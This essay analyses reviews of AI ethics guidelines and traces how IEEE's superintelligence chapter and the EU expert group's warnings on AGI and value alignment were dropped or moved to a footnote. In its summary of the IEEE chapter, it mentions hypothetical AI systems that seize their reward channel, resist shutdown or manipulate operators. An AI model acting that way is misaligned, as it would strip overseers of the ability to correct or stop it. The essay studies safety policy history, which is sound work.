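The Future of Life Institute could have deleted all four principles in the table without changing any of the eleven totals, because each document counts once per category, however many of its principles belong there. The Asilomar list would still count under non-maleficence without principles 5 and 21, because it has a separate principle on safety. It would count under beneficence because of "shared benefit", and under freedom because principle 11 mentions human freedoms.

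Jobin and colleagues were looking for common ground, and broad categories are a sensible tool for that. Their totals are easier to quote than their warning that the agreement was partly superficial. The documents differ on what each principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to carry it out.

### How the result depends on the categories

Zeng and colleagues included the long-term topic of AGI and superintelligence among their ten topics from the start, and found that most of their 27 lists did not cover it. Only one list covered all ten topics. They recommended long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence so that society could prepare for the risks. Jobin and colleagues' totals provided no evidence for or against this conclusion.

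Their scheme also had gaps. The keyword "human value" belongs to a topic called "humanity", together with "education", "dignity" and "human-friendly". A list with a principle on value alignment therefore scores the same on that topic as one with a principle on adding AI courses in schools. "Existential" is not a keyword, so the Asilomar list registers under the long-term topic only because another of its principles uses the word "superintelligence".

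Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen used fewer documents and more categories. For the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, he selected 21 guidelines that he considered relevant to the international debate and checked them for 22 issues. He left out most national documents and company policies but kept well-known ones. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 guidelines, and transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 15. "Human oversight, control, auditing" appeared in 12 and human autonomy in 7. Control is fairly common in this count, although Jobin and colleagues had no code for it. However, Hagendorff's category combines human control in the Asilomar sense with routine audits.

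His grid has a row for "dual-use problem, military, AI arms race" but none for a race between developers. This is odd because he argues elsewhere in the paper that the race for the best AI makes technical precautions and cooperation less likely. His argument is close to the reasoning behind Asilomar principle 5, and he could have checked which of the guidelines he reviewed shared it.

The OpenAI Charter, which describes how OpenAI intends to develop AGI, received 4 marks out of 22, the lowest score of all. The grid has no row for AGI, so the Charter got no credit for its main subject.

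Later reviews covered more documents. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, inspected more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100. They used search patterns to find principles by name, counting any word containing "safe" as safety, and recorded 521 occurrences from 29 countries under 33 keywords. The keywords include "controllability" and "human oversight", but there is no keyword for alignment, AGI or existential risk. They also describe an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues, which sorts principles by theme, such as privacy or international human rights, and by type of issuer.

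*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents and identified at least 17 recurring principles. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, the documents date from 2014 to 2022 and come from 37 countries. Nanowerk's article of the same title reports that most guidelines valued privacy, transparency and accountability, while very few valued truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights.

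Most of these reviews looked mainly for agreement. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon observed that the debate had paid much attention to "common ground" in the guidelines, and they wanted to examine the divergences too. An idea that appears in only a handful of lists won't count as common ground, however much its drafters cared about it.

### Did none of the guidelines discuss existential threats?

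In the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff writes that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discusses the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats, and he calls this the "most striking" omission.

Three documents in his own sample show that this is wrong. The Asilomar list refers to existential risks in principle 21 and to superintelligence in principle 23. The OpenAI Charter is about AGI. IEEE's 2016 draft has a whole chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence.

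The word "malevolent" might exclude arguments like Russell's, which don't assume that the machine has any ill will, but Hagendorff also wrote "or existential threats", and the Asilomar list names those. His claim is also hard to defend by distinguishing a mention from a discussion. A chapter is more than a mention, and although his rule for the grid was to ignore isolated mentions, he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. That exception should apply to the Asilomar list, which has 646 words by his count.

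For the 2020 journal version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff added a 2019 report by the research institute AI Now, bringing the total to 22 guidelines, and dropped the claim that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats. He distinguishes between omissions without a good reason, such as the political abuse of AI, and omissions that "can be justified". He puts AGI among the justified ones because it is "purely speculative". He then qualifies this by suggesting that guidelines could discuss prohibiting some lines of research, since a significant part of the AI community considers AGI and its dangers likely.

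The correction is only partial, because the new version still treats it as a fact that the guidelines do not discuss AGI, even though the OpenAI Charter and the IEEE draft are still in the sample. Tidjon and Khomh repeated the finding in 2022, in a one-sentence summary of Hagendorff's results. Someone who relied on these papers would conclude that the early guidelines had never dealt with AGI, when some had and later ones did not. This is a serious error for the history of these ideas, because nobody would ask why drafters removed AGI if they thought it had never been included.

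### Hagendorff's two explanations

Hagendorff suggests that AGI is missing because most guidelines come from people with a background in computer science or its application, and few from people in philosophy or other "speculative disciplines". He adds that people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, are more likely to fear superintelligence, while "real" experts find the idea of strong AI rather absurd.

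The lists fit this idea poorly. Computer scientists such as Russell helped organise the Asilomar conference, and the resulting list is the one that mentions existential risk. AI4People, chaired by a philosopher and with several law professors among its authors, left existential risk out of its discussion of principles. If anything, this pair suggests the opposite, though two documents are little evidence. Hagendorff did not test the idea either. His table records whether a guideline comes from government, industry or science, and how many of the named authors are women, but not what the authors had studied.

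His other explanation is that the most common issues are those for which technical fixes exist or seem within reach. Researchers have worked on explainable AI, data mining that avoids discrimination and methods that protect privacy, and several companies offer tools for reducing bias. Hagendorff also connects this pattern to the authors being mostly men. Drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, he argues that men tend to treat ethics as a matter of calculation and rules, and women more as a matter of care.

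The point about technical fixes is more plausible, and it might help explain why value alignment vanished from some lists. In 2018, a company that promised fairness could measure error rates for different groups and buy or build software to reduce the gaps, while assuring the alignment of highly autonomous AI was still a research problem.

But the appeal of technical fixes can't fully explain the pattern. The common good appears in as many of the 21 guidelines as safety does, though no software can deliver it. Energy use is easy to measure and engineers know how to reduce it, yet only one guideline in the preprint covers the hidden costs of AI, a row that includes energy. The causal order is also unclear. Companies may have built fairness tools because the public already demanded fairness and guidelines already included it. Testing this would require knowing whether the tools or the demands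 came first for each topic, and the table of marks doesn't include dates.

### What a high count can mean

The totals do show how widespread a word or theme was. In 2019, it was clearly unusual for a drafter to leave out transparency, but not to leave out solidarity. But the reviewers sometimes read more into their numbers. Jobin and colleagues suggest that the many calls for transparency and justice point to an "emerging moral priority". They also found about one and a half times as many references to avoiding harm as to doing good, and inferred that the AI community gives precedence to avoiding harm.

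How often a principle appears is a poor guide to how much priority its drafters gave it. An employee handbook may mention punctuality more often than arson, though the employer presumably considers arson more serious. Jobin and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why transparency appears so often. It may be less an ethical principle in its own right than a condition for carrying out other principles. Drafters who disagree about what AI should be used for can still agree that people should be able to inspect it.

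Counts also can't show why issuers mentioned some topics less than others. When Zeng and colleagues compared types of issuer, they found that companies mentioned collaboration more than others did, and privacy and security less. They guessed that companies avoid privacy and security because these subjects are sensitive for them. That may be true, but the counts would be the same if the companies had covered privacy in separate policies. The groups were also small enough that a few unusual documents could shift the averages.

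The counts also treat documents as separate and equal, even though they differ greatly in length and some draw on others. Hagendorff counted 75 words in Microsoft's principles and 108,092 in the final edition of IEEE's guidelines, but each is one guideline in his totals. Like Jobin and colleagues, he includes AI4People along with several of the lists it was based on. A theme that AI4People took from the Asilomar list can therefore count twice, while one it dropped counts at most once.

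Both reviews also count two versions of IEEE's guidelines as if they came from different organisations. Jobin and colleagues include version 2 and the First Edition, and Hagendorff includes version 1 and the First Edition. If IEEE's drafters removed an idea between versions, the earlier version still adds to that idea's total, and only someone who compares the two texts will notice the change.

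## Why did IEEE publish its guidelines without the chapter on superintelligence?

The first two drafts of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, from 2016 and December 2017, have a chapter titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", but the 2019 First Edition does not. The drafters explain in the acknowledgements that "for timing reasons" they could not include this chapter or two others, on autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). This may well be true, but four chapters that first appeared a year after the one on superintelligence were ready in time.

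A separate committee of volunteers wrote each chapter. In 2016 the superintelligence committee had six members. Its co-chairs were Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Mallah. Mallah was director of advanced analytics at the software company Cambridge Semantics and director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, which held the Asilomar conference in January 2017. The other members were Bart Selman, Roman Yampolskiy, Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

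### What the chapter recommended

The 2016 chapter covers four issues, two technical and two about how developers should behave.

The first is that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The committee started from Russell's problem of a badly specified objective and listed ways it could go wrong. A system might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, fail in conditions that differ from its training, or try dangerous actions to learn from them. Like Russell, the committee expected sufficiently capable systems to seek resources and protect themselves by default.

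The committee wanted developers to put significantly more effort into safety research as capabilities grow. It wanted them to work on known safety problems, build tools that help people understand a system's reasoning, test risky systems in closed environments, and make systems fail gracefully in unfamiliar conditions. Systems should also be "corrigible", meaning they let their operators shut them down or modify them, and help if that is hard to do. IEEE's committee thus made the power to take decisions back an explicit goal for designers, whereas Asilomar principle 16 at most implies it.

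The second issue is that safety may be hard to add later. The committee drew an analogy to the programming language C, whose designers chose a way of storing text that saved memory but made programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more data than the program has room for. Decades later, when the committee wrote, this was still one of the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability. The committee therefore recommended that teams start early with development methods that lead to systems that are easy to align.

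The committee also wanted potentially dangerous systems to be "safe by design", with monitors, tripwires and closed environments only as a backup. A system isn't safe by design if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because they have restricted its actions. This is a demanding standard, since the committee expected realistic systems to come partly from trial and error and gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that improve a system's score), and thought systems built purely by brute force might be quite difficult to align.

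For the third issue, the ethical and safety problems that researchers will face, the committee recommended review boards like those in medicine. Impartial experts would follow a project from the start and agree in advance on events that would trigger a special review, such as a system improving itself rapidly, greatly exceeding expectations or resisting correction. The committee noted that Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had such boards.

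The last issue is that AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The committee wanted researchers to share safety work across companies and countries, and to be able to report a laboratory's poor safety practices without fear of retribution. It was less sure about openness in other research, where publishing a result could be risky. It also encouraged developers to adopt the norm that superintelligence must benefit everyone and serve widely held ethical ideals. The norm comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Asilomar principle 23 repeats it almost word for word.

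The chapter thus covered much of what the Asilomar list would say about advanced AI, in more detail and with more advice for engineers. Race avoidance is the weakest match. The committee proposed cooperation on safety, as Asilomar principle 5 does, but its stated worry was that commercial development would make researchers less open. It didn't say that competition might lead them to cut corners.

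The chapter is less clear about whose values count in value alignment. When the committee discussed which systems are easy to align, it meant alignment with "the interests of the operators". But it also wanted good outcomes to depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. These goals conflict if the operators have bad intentions.

### What changed in the second draft

By December 2017 the guidelines had grown from over 100 contributors to more than 250, and from eight chapters to thirteen. According to the outline in Explore AI Ethics' *IEEE* (2017), the superintelligence chapter kept its title and its four issues, but the drafters reworded all four issues. They also replaced "AI" throughout with "autonomous and intelligent systems", or A/IS.

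| Issue | 2016 draft | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | More capable systems optimise "more complex objective functions" with greater autonomy | More capable systems perform with greater autonomy |
| Adding safety later | "Retrofitting safety" into future, more generally capable systems may be difficult | Designing for safety may be "much more difficult" late in the design lifecycle |
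| Problems for researchers | Arise with "increasingly autonomous and capable" systems | Arise with "increasingly capable" systems |
| Effect on the world | On the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions | On a scale not seen since the Industrial Revolution |

The new wording of the first two issues is closer to ordinary engineering. The first no longer mentions the objective function, which was central to Russell's argument. The second was originally a claim about future, more general AI, but its new wording would also apply to engineering outside AI, such as a bridge. These changes may have made the chapter easier for IEEE's members to accept, though the headings alone don't show whether the recommendations changed too.

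The weapons chapter became more explicit. In 2016 its committee, which Mallah also chaired, recommended meaningful human control of weapons and warned that legitimising autonomous weapons would set dangerous precedents. The 2017 outline adds that development of autonomous weapons by states "could lead to arms races", and also covers their use by police.

IEEE then invited public comment on the second draft and posted the responses in *EADv2 Feedback*, changing only fonts and spacing. The document contains more than 70 submissions, 16 of them from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia.

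One comment is probably about the superintelligence chapter. Emil Vlad, an engineer, went through the draft page by page, and his remark about page 82 comes between those on the methods and personal data chapters, where the superintelligence chapter is. Vlad thought the recommendation on that page was good in theory, but that managers under pressure from customers and competitors often neglect such things to save time and money. He proposed making companies bear the cost of accidents. His argument is close to the reasoning behind race avoidance, and if he did mean this chapter, he wanted it to go further.

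Two other commenters disagreed about how to present the dangers of AI, but neither asked IEEE to remove the chapter. Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, wanted IEEE to stop using images of robots taking over, because sustainability campaigns had shown that fear doesn't work. Nathan Obrien retold Bostrom's story of an AI that fills the world with paperclip factories, and wanted "good and aligned" in the document's title instead of "well-being".

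### The chapter that stayed

The chapter on embedding values is in all three versions. It addresses a different problem from value alignment, despite the similar name. In the First Edition, IEEE expects machines that take part in human communities to follow those communities' social and moral norms. Designers first identify the community that will use the system and which of its norms matter for the system's task. Under the 2016 draft, they then build these norms into the system and evaluate whether the result is compatible with the norms of the people around it.

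Norms mostly govern behaviour, whereas Asilomar principle 10 also covers goals. A system can follow norms while pursuing a bad goal. Suppose a hospital robot's objective is to free up beds as fast as possible. It could follow every norm its designers had listed, such as knocking before entering, keeping records confidential and speaking politely, and still recommend sending patients home too early. More capable systems are more likely to find actions that no norm covers.

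The approach also requires a community with clear boundaries, such as a hospital or a school. But a superintelligent system could affect nearly everyone, including communities whose norms conflict.

For the systems of 2019, however, community norms had an advantage. The Asilomar list leaves open which values AI should align with, whereas designers following IEEE's guidelines could interview nurses and patients and write down what they expect of a robot. The guidelines also acknowledge that norms change and conflict, and that some apply differently to people and machines.

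Still, the community may not always be the right place to look. In his comments, Obrien imagined a maternity clinic in a town with many Jehovah's Witnesses, where a robot recommends a blood transfusion to a mother whose faith forbids it. He used the example to show why designers need to know the local culture, but the mother's refusal would count just as much if she were the only Witness in town.

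The phrase "value alignment" became less prominent even in this chapter. In 2016, one of the chapter's issues was third-party evaluation of a system's "value alignment", but in the 2017 outline the corresponding issue was "Challenges to evaluation by third parties". By then the chapter was mainly about norms, so the new heading may simply have been more accurate.

The First Edition still covers human control. In its summary of legal recommendations, IEEE calls on governments and industry to identify decisions that they should never delegate to autonomous systems, and to adopt rules that ensure effective human control over those decisions. This goes further than Asilomar principle 16, which leaves people free to delegate anything. But when IEEE dropped the superintelligence chapter, it also dropped the technical side of control, the goal of building systems that don't resist shutdown.

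### Delay or exclusion?

The First Edition mentions superintelligence in its acknowledgements, which list the committee and thank Bourgon and Mallah for their leadership. It describes work on the three missing chapters as ongoing, and says they "could" appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or other IEEE publications once they have completed their review and IEEE has accepted them. It gives no date and doesn't promise that the chapters will appear.

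There is good reason to think the chapter was delayed. IEEE also held back the chapter on extended reality, which dealt with matters such as privacy, mental health and job training in virtual environments. It would have had little reason to do that if it wanted to get rid of controversial subjects. Mallah also sat on the executive committee of IEEE's initiative both in 2016 and when the First Edition came out, as did Monique Morrow, who co-led the work on extended reality. It would have been hard for the committee to drop their chapters without their knowledge.

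However, lack of time alone doesn't explain which chapters were late. Five chapters were new in the 2017 draft, and four of them made it into the First Edition: those on affective computing (systems that detect or simulate emotion), policy, classical ethics and well-being. The chapter on law grew from 6 pages in 2016 to 71 in 2019 and was still ready. The superintelligence chapter, by contrast, had already been through two public drafts and was only 7 pages long in the first. Its committee may have been slow or have started a major rewrite.

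The two explanations are compatible. A review takes longer if the reviewers object to the text, so "timing reasons" could truthfully describe a dispute. A dispute over autonomous weapons is easy to imagine, because IEEE has more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries and some of them presumably work on weapons. Reviewers of the superintelligence chapter may have disliked speculation about systems that didn't exist, as many AI researchers did at the time. But this is a guess, and the First Edition contains no sign of such objections. The three committees' submission dates and the reviewers' comments would probably settle the question.

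Whatever IEEE's motive, superintelligence counts here as dropped because earlier versions of the guidelines covered it. It is unclear whether the chapter ever passed IEEE's review. IEEE has since started a second version of the initiative, which cites large language models and generative AI as reasons why strict public safety standards are urgent. Those systems are already in use, whereas the 2016 committee wanted developers to prepare for systems that didn't exist yet.

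The old chapter is still online. A document from IEEE-USA, IEEE's organisation for its American members, links to both the 2017 draft and the First Edition. The draft includes the chapter's advice on shutdown, review boards and sharing safety research, but the First Edition has only the name of the committee that wrote the chapter.

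## How did long-term risk become a footnote in the EU guidelines?

The European Commission's expert group, the AI HLEG, warned in its draft of 18 December 2018 that a self-improving AGI might lose its alignment with human values. In the final guidelines of 8 April 2019, the group kept a short paragraph on long-term concerns, but it dropped the warning about value alignment, moved AGI to a footnote and added that many people consider AGI unrealistic. There is much more evidence about the causes of these changes than about why IEEE omitted its chapter on superintelligence, for which IEEE gave only "timing reasons". Some members of the AI HLEG told journalists about the group's disputes, and its coordinator published an account of the drafting.

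### From section 5.5 to footnote 76

The first chapter of the draft ends with Section 5, "Critical concerns raised by AI". The section's first four parts cover identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. In the last part, 5.5, the AI HLEG turned to "potential longer-term concerns" and gave three examples, each with a footnote. One was artificial consciousness, AI with subjective experience, which might suffer on a large scale and might need rights. Another was artificial moral agents, systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it hard to hold people responsible. The last was AGI that improves itself without supervision, with each generation building a possibly more powerful successor.

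According to footnote 20, the worry about AGI is that "goal-permanence and value alignment would not be assured" after such a process, even if the designers had carefully built human values into the first system. Goal-permanence means that a system keeps its goals as it changes. For example, if each new generation had a 1% chance of distorting the goals it inherited, the original goals would have only about a 60% chance of surviving 50 generations intact. The footnote uses "value alignment" in the Asilomar sense, and it describes a kind of system whose designers couldn't give the assurance that Asilomar principle 10 requires.

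The group argued that such scenarios might be very unlikely today but could do very great harm, so society should invest in reducing the uncertainty about them. This resembles Asilomar principle 21, under which efforts should be in proportion to a risk's expected impact. But the AI HLEG asked mainly for research, and it wrote in another footnote that nobody can compute the probability of a "black swan", an event so rare that it may never have happened before. If so, the expected impact of such an event can't be calculated either.

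| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | End of the first chapter, on ethical purpose | Closing section, after the three chapters |
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, in the main text | AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI, in footnote 76 |
| Reasons for concern | A footnote for each example | None for the individual examples |
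| Disagreement | A note that members did not agree | A remark that many consider the examples unrealistic |
| Response | Research to reduce uncertainty | Regular assessments |

Long-term risk therefore counts as moved to a footnote, and value alignment as dropped. Footnote 76 has more examples than the draft, including superintelligence, but it no longer explains why anyone worries about them. A policymaker who read it would learn only that experts disagree about them.

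The EU guidelines have a paragraph on long-term concerns in the main text, with a footnote attached. Klöver and Fanta are therefore wrong to report in *No red lines*, an article the non-profit AlgorithmWatch published in English, that the long-term section "disappeared completely" and left only a hint in a footnote. But they are right that readers have to look in the footnote to find out what the concerns are.

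Section 5.5 also never had the whole group's support. The AI HLEG noted at the start of section 5 that its members disagreed about how concerning the listed topics were. It added a second note to 5.5 alone, calling it "highly controversial". By contrast, every principle on the Asilomar list had very broad support among the participants.

### The weapons race stayed

The draft says that lethal autonomous weapons can lead to an "uncontrollable arms race on a historically unprecedented level". The final text keeps this warning, which concerns only the weapons race, almost word for word.

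The developer race was unlikely to appear in the guidelines. The AI HLEG took the draft's five principles from AI4People, which had already left the race out. The draft also treats international competition mainly as something for Europe to win, with ethics as the basis of "a unique brand of AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, later described the reasoning to Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education. He said Europe had already lost the technology race in some areas and hoped to catch up by selling AI that people could trust more than American or Chinese products.

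One likely reason the weapons warning survived and the AGI warning did not is that the AI HLEG could cite a September 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on such weapons. A member who wanted to remove the passage would have had to oppose a position the Parliament had already taken. The group cited no comparable authority for its AGI warning in section 5.5. Members could also discuss weapons without first agreeing on whether the technology was possible, since states and companies were already developing it.

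### Human control became narrower

AI4People had called for both individuals and the public to have a say in what to delegate to AI. The draft's principle of autonomy made this mainly an individual right. Consumers and users may decide whether to be subject to AI decisions, and they may opt out or withdraw. A footnote extends this to workers, who may decide individually and collectively how AI operates at their workplace, but the draft has no similar provision for society as a whole.

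The final text has seven requirements instead of the draft's ten, and "human agency and oversight" is the first. The European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists three ways to achieve oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A human "on the loop" can intervene in the design and monitors the system while it runs. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and can decide not to use it in a particular situation.

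Human-in-command comes closest to human control in the Asilomar sense. A hospital with a human in command could decide that software may rank X-rays by urgency but not patients waiting for a transplant. But the guidelines describe the approach as a way to oversee a given AI system, so it doesn't cover a danger that AI4People had described. Many hospitals could each make a reasonable decision and together become unable to do without these systems.

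None of the seven requirements concerns long-term risk. The Commission's page mentions "future generations" under societal and environmental well-being, but as a reason to make AI sustainable and environmentally friendly. In July 2020 the AI HLEG turned the requirements into a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems. Because the checklist was based on the requirements, long-term risk had no obvious place in it.

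### Agreement among 52 people

The Commission set up the AI HLEG in June 2018 and wanted a draft by the end of the year and a final text three months later. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group at the Commission, describes how it worked in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The members met nine times in person before they adopted the guidelines, while also preparing a second report with policy and investment recommendations. Another Commission expert group, on digital change in labour markets, also had nine months but only nine members.

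Under its rules of procedure, the AI HLEG adopted documents by consensus and could vote only if it failed to reach one. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. According to Smuha and a statement on the document's first page, the consensus applied to the document as a whole, so the 52 members did not necessarily all agree with every sentence.

A consensus rule affects which sentences stay in a text. Under consensus, a sentence can pass with few enthusiasts as long as nobody objects strongly enough to hold up the text, whereas a majority vote among 52 people requires 27 supporters, however strongly the others dislike the sentence. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of finding a sentence unacceptable. The sentence would almost certainly win a majority vote, but the chance that all 52 members accept it is 0.95^52, or about 7%.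 If the drafters soften it until each member has only a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that all 52 accept it rises to about 59%.

Real negotiations are less strict than this example, since people accept some things in return for others and their objections aren't independent of one another. But the example shows why drafters who need consensus spend their effort removing reasons to object. The AI HLEG did this in the long-term passage by removing the examples from the main text, recording the disagreement in a footnote and calling for regular assessments without saying who should carry them out.

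The rule probably also protected the passage. Members who cared about long-term risk could object to removing the passage entirely, just as their opponents could object to keeping it as it was. If the "many others" in footnote 76 were a majority of the group, a vote might have removed it.

The group could have outvoted a single member, but a vote would have exposed a split over guidelines that were supposed to offer a common European position, and the deadline was close. Metzinger's European Parliament slides from March 2019 show that the group was still discussing open points at its last meeting on 18 and 19 March and had to deliver the text on the 20th. Even one or two members threatening to leave could therefore have had considerable influence.

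### What the public consultation changed

The AI HLEG asked for public comments on the draft, and specifically on section 5.5. A note by Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in some of the group's workshops, gave the closing date as 18 January 2019. The consultation ran until 1 February instead, and the AI HLEG page for the draft records more than 500 comments. Metzinger's slides show that the group hoped to agree in principle on the first two chapters by 14 February, less than two weeks later.

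When commenters agreed, the group changed the text. Several complained that the draft confused ethics with law, which could make voluntary principles look like a substitute for legal duties. A small "legal task force" reviewed the document, and the final version makes being lawful and being ethical separate conditions for trustworthy AI. Commenters also wanted to know what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs.

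The consultation comments on AGI and artificial moral agents were as divided as the AI HLEG itself. Smuha calls this the consultation's most blatant example of conflicting opinions. The group therefore can't have removed the AGI warning simply because the public asked it to, although the division may have reassured members on both sides that they had support.

Comments from two organisations illustrate the pressure on the chapter as a whole. The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected to the draft's negative tone. The Center, a research institute with offices in Washington and Brussels, wanted the group to separate speculative concerns from proven ones and not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". It also called the hope that trust would make European AI competitive "wishful thinking". The European Humanist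 Federation had the opposite worry, writing in its *EHF comments on EU ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence* that members of the expert group with strong economic incentives would weaken the chapter on critical concerns.

The Center's demand can't fully explain the change to the long-term passage. Section 5.5 already described its examples as speculative and possibly very improbable. The group could have kept that label and the reasons for concern, but it removed the reasons.

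### What became of the red lines

The guidelines were originally going to include "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining them. They held several workshops and proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is.

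Freshfields reports that an earlier, leaked draft listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory" under the heading "Red Lines for the application of AI". By the time the AI HLEG published its draft in December, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". The public consultation can't have caused this change because it had not started.

The group kept the topics on the list in the published draft, but with much less force. It says large-scale scoring of citizens' moral character endangers freedom and autonomy, especially if the authorities use it disproportionately. For scoring in a limited area of life, it asks for transparency and ideally a chance to opt out. It also says the list of concerns might become shorter after the consultation.

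Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. He exaggerated a little. The final text calls certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, absolute and forbids balancing them against other goals. It also says that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger acknowledges in his own slides that such cases can exist.

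These sentences are still weaker than a red line. Suppose a city wants to give each resident a score for good behaviour. If the guidelines had a red line against citizen scoring, the city would have to show that its plan was not citizen scoring. Under the final guidelines, it could decide for itself that the plan respects human dignity, and an outsider would have trouble proving that it had broken the guidelines.

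Metzinger and another member of the group, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, say that industry representatives got rid of the term "red lines". Pachl singles out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

Industry had enough seats to make this plausible. In his slides, Metzinger counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, who also count lobby associations as industry, put the industry total at 26 of the 52 members. Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP had three connections to the group: an employee, Digitaleurope, and the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Only four members were experts in ethics.

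Companies also had a clear motive, because calling a use of AI a "concern" instead of banning it keeps the market open. This makes industry pressure the best available explanation for why the red lines were dropped, although Metzinger and Pachl both wanted a stricter text and so aren't neutral witnesses. Governments may have had reasons to object too, since states buy weapons and use facial recognition. The AI HLEG met officials from the member states in October 2018, before it published the draft, but neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta mention that these officials objected to the red lines.

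### Was it ethics washing?

Metzinger saw the guidelines as part of a larger pattern of "ethics washing", which his slides define as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The term more commonly means adopting principles only for appearance. By Metzinger's definition, a company could follow every principle it signed and still be ethics washing if its aim was to keep parliaments from passing laws. Smuha uses the term in a similar way and cites Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*.

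Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an op-ed for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He thought that the idea of trustworthy AI was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and that it served to develop future markets. But he also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Soon afterwards, Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his appeal to universities to take the debate away from industry.

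Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the AI HLEG interrupted its discussion of possible laws because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. They argue that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. The German association Bitkom (2019), a member of Digitaleurope, welcomed the guidelines on the day they came out and said they should be the basis for all companies that develop or use AI in Europe.

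But the interruption caused little delay. The policy recommendations were due in May 2019 according to the draft, and the group published them on 26 June. Smuha points out that the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider mandatory audits of AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. A group that only wanted to prevent regulation would probably not have asked for this. Smuha also notes that the Commission never promised to hold off on new laws, and the AI Act eventually banned some kinds of social scoring.

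Metzinger also criticized the Commission's next step, its White Paper of February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, wrote that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. At least part of this complaint was about what the Commission did with the group's advice, which lobbyists inside the group could not have decided.

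### Who objected to AGI?

The headline and most of the article by Klöver and Fanta are about industry, but they report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. Both had co-written AI4People.

The report of the threat may not be fully accurate. Klöver and Fanta based their article on interviews with Metzinger and other members, but they don't say who told them about the threat, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. The outcome also doesn't match the reported demand, since the document kept the concerns in a weaker form and Smuha says every member signed it. Perhaps Dignum and Floridi objected to the draft's wording and accepted the footnote as a compromise, or perhaps the source exaggerated what they had said.

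Smuha describes the argument in more detail. No other topic caused as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents, and the members debated them until the last hour of their last meeting. On the most controversial points, she writes, the divisions often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks.

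The final text fits this description closely. Most members accepted that long-term concerns deserve attention, and that point is in the main text. The examples they couldn't agree on are in the footnote, next to the statement that many consider them unrealistic.

Smuha, who had helped run the process and had an interest in defending it, argues that the consensus rule prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. The rule did stop a group from adding text the others opposed, but it also made it easier to keep text out, so industry could still have blocked the red lines. Her statement about AGI is stronger evidence, because Klöver and Fanta, who were far more critical of the process, also describe a dispute among academics.

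Companies also had less reason to care about AGI than about red lines. A ban on automatic identification could have lost some of them customers, whereas a paragraph on self-improving AGI would not have reduced anyone's sales in 2019. They may have disliked the alarming tone, as the Center for Data Innovation did, and some may have supported Dignum and Floridi. But academic scepticism about AGI would probably have been enough to weaken the passage even if no company had taken part.

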